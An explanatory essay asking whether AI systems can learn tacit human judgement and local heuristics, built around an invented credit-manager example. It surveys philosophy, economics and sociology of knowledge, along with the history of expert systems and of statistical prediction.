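# Can AI systems learn tacit human judgement from practice?

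## What are tacit judgement and local heuristics?

Tacit judgement is the ability to decide well in a particular case without being able to explain fully how. Nurses, mechanics, editors and loan officers rely on it, usually together with local heuristics, which are rules of thumb learned in one workplace that may not hold in the next. An AI system might acquire such judgement from text, from records of what practitioners did, or from its own trial and error. Whether it can depends a good deal on exactly what the practitioner knows.

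In an invented example, a farm supplier sells seed, fertiliser and diesel on account. Under its written policy, credit stops once a payment is 60 days late. The credit manager may make exceptions, but the policy has no criteria for them. In June, two wheat growers, Dunn and Pryce, are both 70 days late. They owe similar sums, farm similar acreages and have paid late about equally often, so their files look almost the same. Harvest is eight weeks away. The manager lets Dunn buy diesel for the combine on credit but refuses Pryce.

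A colleague asks why, and the manager answers that Dunn will pay when the wheat is in and Pryce might not. When the colleague presses her, she adds that Dunn rang before the invoice fell due to warn that the money would be late, and that the delivery driver thought his crop looked well. Pryce rang only after the second reminder, and something in the way he talked about the autumn bothered her, but she can't say what. She has done the job for nineteen years, and most of the farmers she waits for pay in September.

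### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person acts on but cannot, or does not, fully put into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its best-known wording in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell."

An earlier paper, Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962), explains how this can happen. A cyclist stays upright by coordinating many small muscular acts, but may not know what they are or may be quite wrong about them. Polanyi distinguishes two ways of being aware of something. The cyclist attends to the ride as a whole and relies on the muscular acts without attending to them. Switching attention to the parts spoils the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat instead of the ball and misses the stroke.

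According to Polanyi, recognition works in the same way. Almost any description of a friend's face would also fit many strangers, yet we recognise the friend at a glance. The British police then built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of features such as eyes, lips and chins, and even then used the composite only as one clue among others. Medical students read lists of symptoms in textbooks but learn to recognise the disease at the bedside, with a teacher present. Similarly, the credit manager listening to Pryce attends to whether he will pay, relying on details of his talk that she never singles out.

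People can sometimes learn to describe what they at first know only tacitly. Polanyi cites an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect the shock at the right moments, but named the wrong syllables when questioned. Polanyi adds that in studies of this sort, people could readily observe the cues once someone had identified them.

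### Knowing how, and judgement

Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, had drawn a related distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something. Ryle imagines a clever chess player who teaches a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises and can recite them all but still plays badly, because he fails to see which maxim fits the position or can't work out how to apply it. Giving him a further maxim about when to use the others doesn't solve the problem, because he would need to know how to apply that one too.

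Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how is a separate kind of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* describes the view that it isn't, and that knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way to swim. The obvious objection is that a pupil who can't swim could watch a swimmer, be truthfully told "that is a way you could swim too", and believe it, but still be unable to swim. Some defenders reply that the pupil knows the right fact but does not yet grasp it in a practical way. A supplement to the encyclopedia's entry on Ryle, *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, cautions that Ryle used the two phrases in a technical sense, and that in ordinary English they often mean the same thing. For example, a trained puppy knows how to sit on command and knows that it should. The credit case doesn't depend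 on settling this dispute, because both sides agree that the pupil can't swim.

Judgement is deciding what to do in a particular case when no stated rule settles it. The manager could write "be lenient before harvest" into the policy, and it would be good advice, but a new clerk who followed it would give diesel to both Dunn and Pryce.

### Local heuristics

"Be lenient before harvest" is a heuristic, or rule of thumb. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes that ignore information. Their simplest example is a baseball outfielder catching a ball. He fixes his gaze on the ball, starts running, and adjusts his speed so that the angle of gaze stays constant, which brings him to where the ball comes down. He never computes the trajectory and can ignore the wind, spin, distance and air resistance.

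The trick works only if the ball is already high in the air. Gigerenzer and Brighton study conditions of this kind, asking in which environments a given heuristic succeeds or fails. Much psychology since the 1970s has instead treated heuristics as a source of error.

A heuristic doesn't have to be tacit. In *Heuristic decision making*, Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011) count both conscious and unconscious processes as heuristics. The manager can put her harvest rule into four words, but she can't say what bothered her about Pryce.

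A heuristic is local when it works in one workplace, area or group and may fail outside it. The harvest rule works in this district because the customers grow wheat, which brings in money once a year, so even a sound farm can be short of cash by June. Suppose the manager moves to a dairy district, where the milk cheque arrives every month. A farmer there who is 70 days late in June has had two cheques and paid the supplier from neither, so the same lateness is a bad sign.

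The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) described this sort of knowledge in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* as "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who makes a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers and the estate agent who knows of temporary opportunities. Time matters in these examples as much as place. If the grain merchants began paying growers in advance, the harvest rule would become outdated even in the place where it was learned. The writer James C. Scott uses the Greek word *metis* for practical skill of this kind. In a passage that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes, Scott contrasts knowledge "embedded in local experience" with the more general, abstract knowledge that states use.

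### Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorts tacit knowledge by what stands in the way of making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words but hasn't been. As Collins explains in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, this is because someone is keeping a secret or doesn't realise what the other person needs to hear, not for any deeper reason. Dunn's early phone call is an example, since the manager would have mentioned it to anyone who asked, but nobody did until June. Collins found a good deal of this kind of knowledge in the 1970s, when he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. American laboratories had already built one, and written instructions existed. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a critical essay on Collins's book, quotes the finding that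 no scientist succeeded using only published or other written sources. Those who copied the laser had got some crucial part of what they needed from personal contact.

Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body. The standard example is balancing on a bicycle. Typing is another, since skilled typists slow down if they consciously follow the rules they first learned by. Collins holds that science can in principle make this kind of knowledge explicit. Polanyi gave a formula for the bicycle, in which a rider tilting at an angle α, at speed v, should steer towards that side in a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Nobody can ride by following the formula, though a robot with fast enough reactions might. The manager's ability to hear strain in a voice is probably partly somatic.

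Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group and changes as the group changes. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) contrasts a salute with a greeting. A soldier can salute with the same movement every time, but a greeting has to vary with the company, and one that suits one setting can come across as a joke or as hostile in another. Farmers in the supplier's district share an understanding of how much lateness is normal, and of what it means to ring before the due date rather than after it. If they all moved to an app that sent automatic notices, an early warning would no longer mean much, and the manager would have to notice the change.

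Collins thinks nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", though he allows that some future science of the social might. His claim is about explaining this knowledge, and a learner may not need an explanation to acquire it. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, grants that recent AI systems could keep up with changing human knowledge by learning from the internet. Collins and Thorne point to an obstacle, which is that experts build up much of their tacit knowledge in conversation within closed groups, and little of it is written down.

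Most skills mix all three kinds. In Collins's example, a machine can take over much of what a master baker does, but deciding how much variation in the finished product is acceptable still depends on collective knowledge. It makes more sense to classify the pieces of a practitioner's knowledge separately than to classify the skill as a whole.

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects to how Collins classifies bicycle riding. He counts it as less tacit because a robot might do it from a formula, but the robot makes no difference to how a human cyclist knows how to ride. On this view, Collins is classifying tasks rather than what a person knows. The essay also questions one detail of the laser story. Early builders copied a short electrical lead from working designs without knowing that its length mattered. Their lasers worked, but it is hard to say that anyone *knew* the lead had to be short.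 The same doubt applies to the case of Pryce. The manager's unease may come from nineteen years of listening to farmers, or she may just dislike him, and she could be unable to explain it in either case.

### Three questions that people run together

An argument over whether a machine can learn the manager's judgement may really be about any of three things.

One question is whether anyone can state the judgement in words that another person or a model could apply. An outside observer may be able to do this even when the practitioner can't. But a good statement can still be useless to the person who receives it, as Ryle's chess maxims were to the player.

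Another question is whether a learner can pick the judgement up from examples. Polanyi says that teaching by example leaves a gap, which the pupil must bridge by his own intelligent effort. If he succeeds, he has discovered something the teacher was unable to tell him. So people can learn from examples what nobody can state, as they do when they learn to recognise a face. A learner may also be unable to find a rule in examples even though the rule is easy to state. "Trust the ones who ring first" is a simple rule, but the supplier's ledger has no column for phone calls, so a learner could study a million rows without finding it.

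Another question is whether the learner can use the judgement well outside the setting where it was learned. Ryle distinguishes drill, which produces blind habits such as a recruit's sloping of arms, from training, such as learning to read a map, which teaches the recruit to recognise and correct mistakes. A clerk who has sat beside the manager for five summers might match her judgement on every wheat grower in the district and then badly misjudge the first dairy farmer, with nothing in the clerk's record on wheat growers to give warning. A clerk who understood that lateness in June is harmless because a wheat grower's income comes once a year would at least know what to ask about a dairy herd.

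### Some terms from machine learning

In machine learning, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers. A computer adjusts those numbers during training, so no programmer has to write out the rules. The examples a model learns from are its training data. A language model learns from an enormous body of text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from what comes before. Once it predicts well, it can write by producing a piece, adding it to the text and predicting again. Chatbots run on language models trained further to answer people.

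The prompt is the text someone gives the model when using it. It might contain the supplier's credit policy, Dunn's file and a request for a decision. A different prompt can change the answer a great deal, but it doesn't change the model's numbers.

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, does change them. The supplier could collect several thousand of the manager's past decisions, pair each with the customer's file, and train the model to give the answer she gave.

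Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers for the model to copy. The model makes its own attempts, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. For credit decisions, the supplier might use the money received by the end of October minus what it lent. Somebody has to choose the reward, and they can choose badly. This one ignores whether Dunn is still a customer in five years.

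Much work has no such figure, for example the letter that turns Pryce down without losing his business for good. For such work, developers often use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or another model uses to score the work. A rubric contains only what someone managed to write down, so developers face the same problem of stating the judgement when they score the work.

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with access to tools. It might open Dunn's account, read the old emails, write to ask how the crop looks, and decide what to do once the reply arrives. A model that receives only the file can't tell Dunn from Pryce, because they are the same on file.

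## Why might judgement resist being written down as rules?

Suppose the supplier asks the manager to write down how she tells a Dunn from a Pryce, so that a clerk or a computer program can carry on when she retires. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and sociologists have given at least five separate reasons why her list would be inadequate, which people often combine into a single argument about what computers can't do. Most of these reasons concern rules that a person states, and a machine that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to state them. A reason why the manager can't write down her rules may or may not also be a reason why a machine can't learn her judgement.

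### Experts can't report what guides them

The manager may not know her own rules. Skilled people rely on cues and mental processes that they can't identify, so anything she writes down will leave out part of what she does.

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, supports the premise about cues with examples from perception. If you move a hand back and forth in front of your eyes, its image keeps changing in size, shape and colour, yet you see one unchanging hand. You do this by using many clues, some at the edge of the visual field and others in the eye muscles and the inner ear. Looking at a finger through a pinhole cuts off the clues at the edge, and the finger then seems to swell as it comes closer. You could observe the clues at the edge directly if you wanted to, but you can't experience the contraction of the eye muscles at all. If some of the manager's cues are like those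 contractions, careful questioning won't reveal them.

People usually give reasons for their behaviour when asked, but those reasons may be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which psychologists changed people's behaviour and also asked about their feelings. In one, subjects received painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated it. The experimenters gave some of them a good reason to continue and others a poor one. Those given the poor reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, apparently because they had decided that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain than the others.

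Most of the studies in the review found no significant difference in what people reported, even though their behaviour had changed. Nisbett and Wilson also asked the investigators how closely reports and behaviour were correlated. Only three still had the data to answer, and in all three cases the correlation was close to zero. In another experiment, people wrote essays against their own opinions and came to hold the view they had argued for. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they said they had thought the same all along.

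Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their responses by asking what would plausibly cause them, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. These explanations are correct when the real cause is plausible. "He rang before the invoice fell due" is a plausible reason for trusting Dunn, and the manager might offer it even if something else had led her to trust him. In that case, her written rules would be wrong as well as incomplete.

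These experiments mostly studied changes of attitude in a laboratory rather than experts at work. The psychologists Ericsson and Simon also disputed Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion. They defended some kinds of verbal report, especially what people say while they are still working on a problem. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats the dispute as typical of how polarised views of introspection had become. If Ericsson and Simon are right, the manager might describe her judgement more accurately by thinking aloud during Pryce's call than by explaining herself a week later.

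Even if the argument is right, people can still learn the judgement. Polanyi's own examples are pupils who learn from practice what their teachers can't tell them. A machine can do something similar. A neural network, the kind of model behind today's language models, is fully formal. Its numbers and the arithmetic that combines them determine its output, and an engineer could print them all out. But nobody wrote them as rules, and the printout would teach the new clerk nothing about farmers. So a formal procedure could still do the job even if nobody can write the rules. The network does need access to the cues, though. If the cue was Pryce's tone of voice, the network would need recordings of the calls.

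### The Dreyfus model of skill

The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, offered an account of how experts come to lose touch with rules. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, describe its stages:

- A novice follows explicit rules about features that anyone can recognise without experience. A new clerk stops credit at 60 days.
- An advanced beginner starts to notice patterns met through repeated exposure, such as the sound of an engine under too much strain.
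- A competent performer chooses a plan, which makes some things relevant and lets others recede. A cook might plan a meal so that the cold salad is ready before the hot pasta. At this stage people also become more emotionally involved in how things turn out.
- A proficient performer sees at once what matters in a situation, but still deliberates about what to do.
- An expert in a familiar situation acts without deliberating.

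Some people reach a sixth stage, mastery, in which they experiment deliberately and may change how others do the work. The Dreyfus brothers wrote that at the fifth stage, when things are going normally, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions; they do what normally works". On this view, someone who asks the manager for her rules is asking for something she stopped using years ago. The brothers made this kind of criticism of 1980s expert systems, programs built from rules that specialists had stated.

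The psychologist Fernand Gobet objects that the Dreyfus model leaves out most of the mechanisms behind expertise. In his account, experts store many chunks, which are familiar groups of elements they recognise as one unit, and templates, which are larger patterns with slots for details that vary. A chess player recognises a familiar arrangement of pieces, which brings a few promising moves to mind, and then checks those moves by looking ahead. Gobet argues that the model badly underestimates how much experts rely on this analysis and search.

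B. Scot Rousse, a co-author of the 2026 article, is a party to the dispute. He and Stuart Dreyfus answered Gobet in 2018, Gobet replied, and the two responded again in 2021. As Rousse and Scapini present the defence, experts in the model act without deliberating only in familiar situations. Part of an expert's intuition, they say, is sensing when a familiar situation has become new and needs deliberate attention. They add that experts who want to keep improving return to effortful practice, which would reconcile the model with research that explains expertise by such practice.

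This defence is a partial concession, because both accounts now describe experts as thinking through unusual cases, which are the kind supervisors tend to bring them. The accounts still differ on how experts judge familiar cases quickly, and an expert's description of how that feels can't settle the question, for the reasons Nisbett and Wilson gave.

Neither account rules out a machine that learns. Programs can store patterns and search ahead, so Gobet's version of expertise is fairly close to what computers already do. The Dreyfus version, in which skill grows out of experience with many situations, sounds more like training a network than programming one. But in that version, caring how things turn out also plays a part, and a model trained on old files has no obvious equivalent. It isn't clear whether a machine would need an equivalent to make the same decisions.

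### Polanyi's paradox

The economist David Autor (2014) applied Polanyi's remark to automation in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. He argued that to computerise a task, a programmer must understand every step and write it into a program. But people perform many tasks without knowing the steps, such as cracking an egg on the edge of a bowl, identifying a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph. Programmers therefore can't automate those tasks, however cheap computing becomes. Autor called this constraint Polanyi's paradox.

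Autor used the paradox to explain which jobs had been disappearing. Computers took over bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive production, all of which follow explicit procedures. They were much less able to replace managers and professionals, whose work calls for judgement, or cleaners and care workers, whose work calls for physical adaptability. In the United States, sales, office, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 per cent of employment in 1979 to 46 per cent in 2012. Autor also names other causes, including foreign trade and the decline of unions, so the figures don't measure the effect of the paradox alone.

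Even then, Autor described two ways round the constraint. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a task no longer needs flexibility. Robots fit windscreens to new cars on an assembly line, where every car arrives in the same position, while technicians replace broken windscreens. The farm supplier could similarly take security over every customer's crop. It would lose some customers, but would need to judge people's tone on the phone less. Engineers can also use machine learning, in which a program infers from examples what nobody could tell it. Autor found its results in 2014 inconsistent and thought the obstacles to automating judgement and common sense remained immense.

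Autor's view of machines has changed a good deal since. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Autor describing the inability to master tasks that require tacit knowledge as a limit of computing before AI. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) argues that AI can combine rules with acquired experience, and so could help more workers make decisions now left to doctors, lawyers and other elite experts. In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) go further and write that AI "has arguably overcome Polanyi's paradox". In their view, machines now readily acquire tacit knowledge but can almost never explain it to people, which Autor calls Polanyi's revenge.

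Autor and Thompson use "learn" to mean accurately predicting what an unstated rule would lead to, and take no position on whether the machine understands. In their example, a medical system programmed to use ten variables will never discover that an eleventh matters, but a machine learning system can. It can do so only if somebody recorded the eleventh variable, and nobody at the supplier recorded Dunn's phone call.

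The paradox still circulates in its older form. *Why AI can't replicate the experienced executive's gut instinct* (2026), a notice from MIT's School of Humanities, Arts, and Social Sciences, describes a Forbes article that cites Autor's research to argue that AI can't mimic intuition. Autor's 2014 argument doesn't support that conclusion, because it concerned what programmers could write down and already treated learning from examples as a possible way around that limit.

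### Applying a rule also takes judgement

Even if the manager could report everything that guides her, she would still face a difficulty that Immanuel Kant raised in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). To use a rule, a person must recognise that it covers the case. If that recognition always required another rule, the second rule would need a third, and so on without end. People do apply rules, so at some point they must recognise cases without consulting another rule. Kant observes that a doctor or a judge can know many excellent rules and still make mistakes in applying them. Ryle's chess player had the same trouble with his maxims.

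Polanyi argues that explicit knowledge always depends on someone's tacit ability to understand and apply it, and that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". He gives the example of someone who has never seen a car but learns a driving manual by heart. That person would still have to work out which objects the words referred to, sit at the wheel and try the operations. The text would move to the back of his mind only as he practised.

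A computer can apply rules without judgement, but people have already used judgement to prepare the cases. The computer's circuits carry out each instruction directly, so it never has to look up a further rule about how to follow that instruction. A program can stop credit whenever the number in the "days late" field passes 60. But if the farmer disputes the delivery and has paid half, a person has to decide whether the invoice is late at all before typing the number.

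A model that reads the farmer's emails can also take over some of that work, because training can shape how it recognises cases. The regress therefore doesn't prevent learning. Kant thought that examples and practice sharpen judgement where further rules can't.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) describes a problem that also applies to learning from examples. A pupil learns to continue a series by adding two, and does so correctly up to 1,000. He then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. The numbers he saw in training fit both the rule the teacher meant and a rule that adds two up to 1,000 and four after that. More examples would rule out this misunderstanding but leave others possible.

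A learner given only the manager's decisions is in a similar position. Her decisions about wheat growers fit "wait until September" just as well as "wait until the customer's income arrives". Both rules give the same answer for every wheat grower in the district, but different answers for a dairy farm. Still, people and trained models usually continue a series as the teacher intended, because they already have expectations about which continuations are natural. How far a model's expectations match the manager's has to be tested, preferably on cases where the candidate rules give different answers.

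### Nobody can list the exceptions in advance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), considers a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is much less clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart calls this feature of rules open texture and gives two reasons for it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts. And because they haven't thought about the toy car, they haven't decided how much they care about quiet in the park compared with a child's fun. Any general rule therefore leaves some cases open, and somebody has to settle them when they arise.

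Hart thought that rules nevertheless settle most cases. In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), the philosopher John McDowell makes the stronger claim about ethics that a kind person's knowledge is not a code at all. He argues that however carefully a person writes down what kindness requires, cases will turn up in which following the code mechanically strikes her as wrong. In his view, a kind person has a reliable sensitivity to what situations call for, and any list of principles is only a rough summary of it.

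Autor gives the example of an engineer who wants a program to recognise chairs, and specifies legs, arms, a seat and a back. Many chairs have no arms or no back, so the engineer makes those optional, and the program begins to accept tables. The manager would have the same problem as soon as she wrote "be lenient before harvest". She would have to add "unless hail has flattened the crop", then "unless the crop was insured", then a clause about farmers who have already sold the grain to pay another creditor.

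A model trained on examples doesn't need the list, because it gives some answer to every new case based on how the case resembles those it has seen. Recognising a chair is no longer hard for a machine. McDowell's argument is about codes that people write in general terms. It is hard to see how it extends to a network with billions of parameters that takes in the whole description of a case, unless one assumes that no fixed procedure could match human sensitivity. McDowell's examples don't establish that, and people with good judgement also get cases wrong.

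Autor reported in 2014 that some researchers expected machine learning to be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions. For example, a program that identifies chairs by their appearance rather than their purpose may fail to infer that a traffic cone, which looks a little like a chair, would make a poor seat. Today's models can reason about what an object is for, so the example is dated, but the worry about rare cases is still reasonable where a model has seen few of them and mistakes have serious consequences.

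Hart's point about undecided aims is harder for a learner to overcome. Suppose a drought leaves half the district unable to pay. The supplier could give its customers more time and risk bankruptcy, or protect itself and ruin some of them. The manager's record doesn't contain the answer, because neither she nor the owners have ever had to choose. A model might suggest a sensible policy, but it would be proposing a new decision rather than reproducing her judgement, and the owners would have to decide whether to accept it.

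### The facts are scattered and soon out of date

The manager also knows things that aren't skills. For example, she knows that Dunn's crop looks well, and could tell anyone who asked. Hayek used knowledge of this kind to argue against central economic planning. Good decisions, he argued, depend on facts about particular times and places, and these facts are scattered among many people. They keep changing, so reports go out of date. Turning them into statistics for a central office also means lumping together things that differ in location, quality and other details, and a decision may depend on those details. The central office therefore can't decide well from its statistics, and has to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

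Hayek thought economists overlooked this because totals look steady. They stay steady only because people keep making small adjustments, as when one supplier fails to deliver and another steps in at once. A yearly figure for bad debts hides the manager's work in the same way, since it may barely change for a decade while she makes hundreds of exceptions to keep it steady.

Prices convey some local knowledge in compressed form. In Hayek's example, if a source of tin fails, the price rises and users all over the world economise, though hardly any of them know why. The manager can similarly infer something about the autumn income of all her customers from the price of wheat, but that can't help her choose between Dunn and Pryce.

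James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) shows that local knowledge is sometimes easy to put into words. Squanto is said to have advised European settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac that gives a planting date is right only for some places and some years. The oak leaf rule works over a wider area because the tree responds to the local spring, but someone has to look at the tree. The harvest rule could also work in other places if the manager restated it as "wait until the customer's main income arrives". The dairy district could use that version, provided someone there found out when the milk cheques came.

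Hayek's argument limits the data a machine can have, but leaves open whether it could learn to use local facts well. A fixed dataset holds only what people recorded, as things stood at the time. This limit has partly eased since 1945. Hayek was thinking of statistics, which require someone to sort facts into categories, whereas a language model can read the driver's remark about Dunn's crop as the driver typed it. An agent could also ask the driver for current information. But if the driver hasn't noticed the crop or won't mention it, more computing can't supply the missing fact.

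The economist Lynne Kiesling goes further in *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, arguing that some knowledge doesn't exist until a person faces a choice. She was replying to Daron Acemoglu, who had asked whether Hayek would have accepted central planning if planners had far more computing power, and she answers that because of this, computation was never the main problem. Few people could say in the abstract what they would pay for a can of sparkling water. They find out when they see one for $1.99 at an airport with a free drinking fountain nearby, or after walking five miles on a hot day. Similarly, the manager may have had no view about trusting Pryce with diesel until Pryce asked for it.

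This is a good reason to doubt that past data contain the knowledge itself, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can be used to predict what people will choose. A shop can forecast its sales on a hot day quite well without knowing what anyone is thinking, and a model might forecast the manager's answer about Pryce before she had formed it. Kiesling accepts that AI can make such predictions from past data, but not that they can substitute for people choosing. A good forecast might be enough for the supplier, which mainly wants to know who will pay.

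### Some practices change as the group changes

In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch distinguish actions that are done the same way each time, such as a salute, from actions that vary with the setting, such as a greeting. A machine can copy the movements of a golf swing, but writing a love letter requires knowing which variations are acceptable at the time, and only someone who shares the group's understanding knows that. Because machines aren't members of any group, Collins and Kusch conclude that they can mimic only the actions that stay the same.

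This is a persuasive argument against writing the rules down. A manual on how to refuse credit without giving offence would need constant revision, and only someone who already knew how could write it. But as an argument against AI systems learning such judgement, it depends on the premise that only a member of the group can keep up. Language models cast doubt on that premise, since they vary a letter to suit its reader without belonging to the reader's circle. Collins now accepts that they could keep up through the internet, though not with what experts say only in closed groups.

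A member of the group also gets corrected. If a new clerk takes the wrong tone with an old customer, he will probably hear about it at the next market, from the customer or someone else. The supplier can set up the work so that complaints reach a model that drafts the letters, but otherwise the model gets no such correction.

Using a model can change the practice. Suppose the supplier starts recording phone calls and trains a model that gives farmers more time to pay if they ring before the due date. Farmers learn this, and those in serious trouble begin ringing early too. An early call is still a good sign in the records from previous summers, and the supplier won't learn otherwise from its own figures until September, when those farmers fail to pay.

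## What happened when people wrote down or modelled expert judgement?

Long before language models, people tried two ways of turning expert judgement into a procedure. Programmers interviewed specialists and wrote their rules into programs, but the interviews were slow and the rules needed constant revision. Psychologists instead fitted simple formulas to cases that experts had judged. These formulas took little work to build and often predicted better than the experts did, which annoyed many professionals.

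### Expert systems

The expert systems that the Dreyfus brothers criticised were meant to solve problems by applying substantial knowledge of a specific field (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, *Expert Systems*, 1986). A programmer called a knowledge engineer would go through cases with a specialist and turn the specialist's answers into if-then rules. The specialist then pointed out mistakes in the program's conclusions on new cases, and the engineer changed the rules. The credit manager might begin with "if the customer grows wheat and harvest is less than ten weeks away, extend credit". When the program approved Pryce, she would object, and the engineer would ask her for a rule that refused him.

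MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues built at Stanford University in the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. It contained several hundred rules. A typical rule gave a bacterium's likely identity based on its shape and its reaction to a laboratory stain, with a number for how strongly those findings supported the conclusion. The team planned to gauge how complete the rules were by counting the counterexamples that required them to add or change a rule.

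An early study of MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for infections, gave encouraging results, but the specialists who assessed its advice knew it came from a program and disagreed with one another about the best treatment. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979) gives these as reasons for running a blinded test. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) report that test in *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*. MYCIN and nine people each chose treatments for ten cases, and eight experts on meningitis rated the choices without knowing who had made them. The experts found 65 per cent of MYCIN's choices acceptable, against 42.5 to 62.5 per cent for the five specialists on Stanford's faculty. Since they rejected about a third of even the best set, there was no agreed standard for a program to copy. MYCIN never went into routine hospital use.

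XCON did go into routine use. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered machines made up of many parts. XCON checked that an order was complete and worked out how the parts fitted together. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year.

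But Digital kept bringing out new products, and by 1987 its engineers were changing roughly half of XCON's 6,200 or so rules every year. Most of this knowledge was easy to put into words, since it concerned which cable fits which cabinet. Upkeep was expensive because the facts kept changing, which is the difficulty Hayek described.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist and leading promoter of expert systems, treated acquiring experts' knowledge as a central technical problem in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) and later called it the field's bottleneck. Fairly simple reasoning software was good enough, and a program's performance depended mostly on how much knowledge it contained. But that knowledge could be added only as fast as one engineer could get it out of one specialist. Looking back in *Tiger in a Cage* (1993), Feigenbaum still rated expert systems' performance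 as often world-class, though only in narrow areas.

### Getting at what experts don't volunteer

Experts who are asked how they decide tend to give the plausible reasons that Nisbett and Wilson warned about, so researchers have developed several ways to avoid asking that question.

In a think-aloud protocol, the expert works through a case while saying whatever comes to mind, and the researcher records it. The manager would open the two files and talk as she read. The transcript would show what she looked at, in what order, and where she hesitated. It would leave out anything that influenced her without her noticing.

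In the repertory grid, which the psychologist George Kelly devised in the 1950s, the interviewer names three of the manager's customers and asks her how two of them are alike and differ from the third. Given Dunn, Pryce and another grower, she might say that Dunn and the other man "tell me before I have to ask". The interviewer turns that remark into a scale and has her rate all her customers on it. Another three names may produce another scale, and they continue until she has nothing new to add. She never has to explain a decision, and the scales are in her own terms.

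Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied fire commanders, developed the critical decision method with colleagues. The interviewer picks one difficult incident that the expert handled and goes over it with her several times, first to establish what happened and when. On later passes, the interviewer stops at each decision to ask what the expert noticed, what she expected to happen next, and what a beginner would have missed. The method is one form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding the cues and strategies behind skilled work.

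The best-known success is a study of neonatal intensive care nurses, described in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The nurses could spot babies developing life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. When the researchers asked about particular incidents, they found a range of cues, including some that no nursing or medical publication had described and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a different hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. So experts who can't explain their judgement at first may still be able to put what they know into words.

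Experts who describe a procedure unaided leave out about 70 per cent of its decisions, according to a rough estimate by the education researcher Richard Clark and colleagues, who worked largely with surgeons. They compared the unaided descriptions with a fuller account built from structured interviews with several experts. The true share could be higher, because decisions that never came up in the interviews aren't counted as omissions.

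These methods take a lot of labour. *Unveiling the Unspoken* (Khalili and Jahanbakht, 2025), a review of 126 publications, describes the field as moving from manual work towards automated extraction, which now includes the use of language models. Interviews also produce only candidate cues. The manager may sincerely report that she listens for a certain tone of voice, but only the payment records can show whether farmers with that tone pay late.

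### Formulas against clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula is right more often when both predict what will happen to the same people.

One of the earliest comparisons of expert judgement with a simple formula dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess studied 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age and previous offences, were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists made their own predictions. The psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*). They also left many cases undecided, whereas the count gave a prediction for everyone.

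Meehl collected about 20 such studies in a book in 1954. After a later correction to one study that he had scored for the clinicians, the statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in every study. Grove and Meehl's review covers 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to job performance and bankruptcy. They counted a clear win only where the gap was about as large as that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. By that standard, the statistical method won 64 times, the experts won 8, and the other 64 were roughly equal. The final version, published in 2000, moved one of the statistical method's wins to the roughly equal group.

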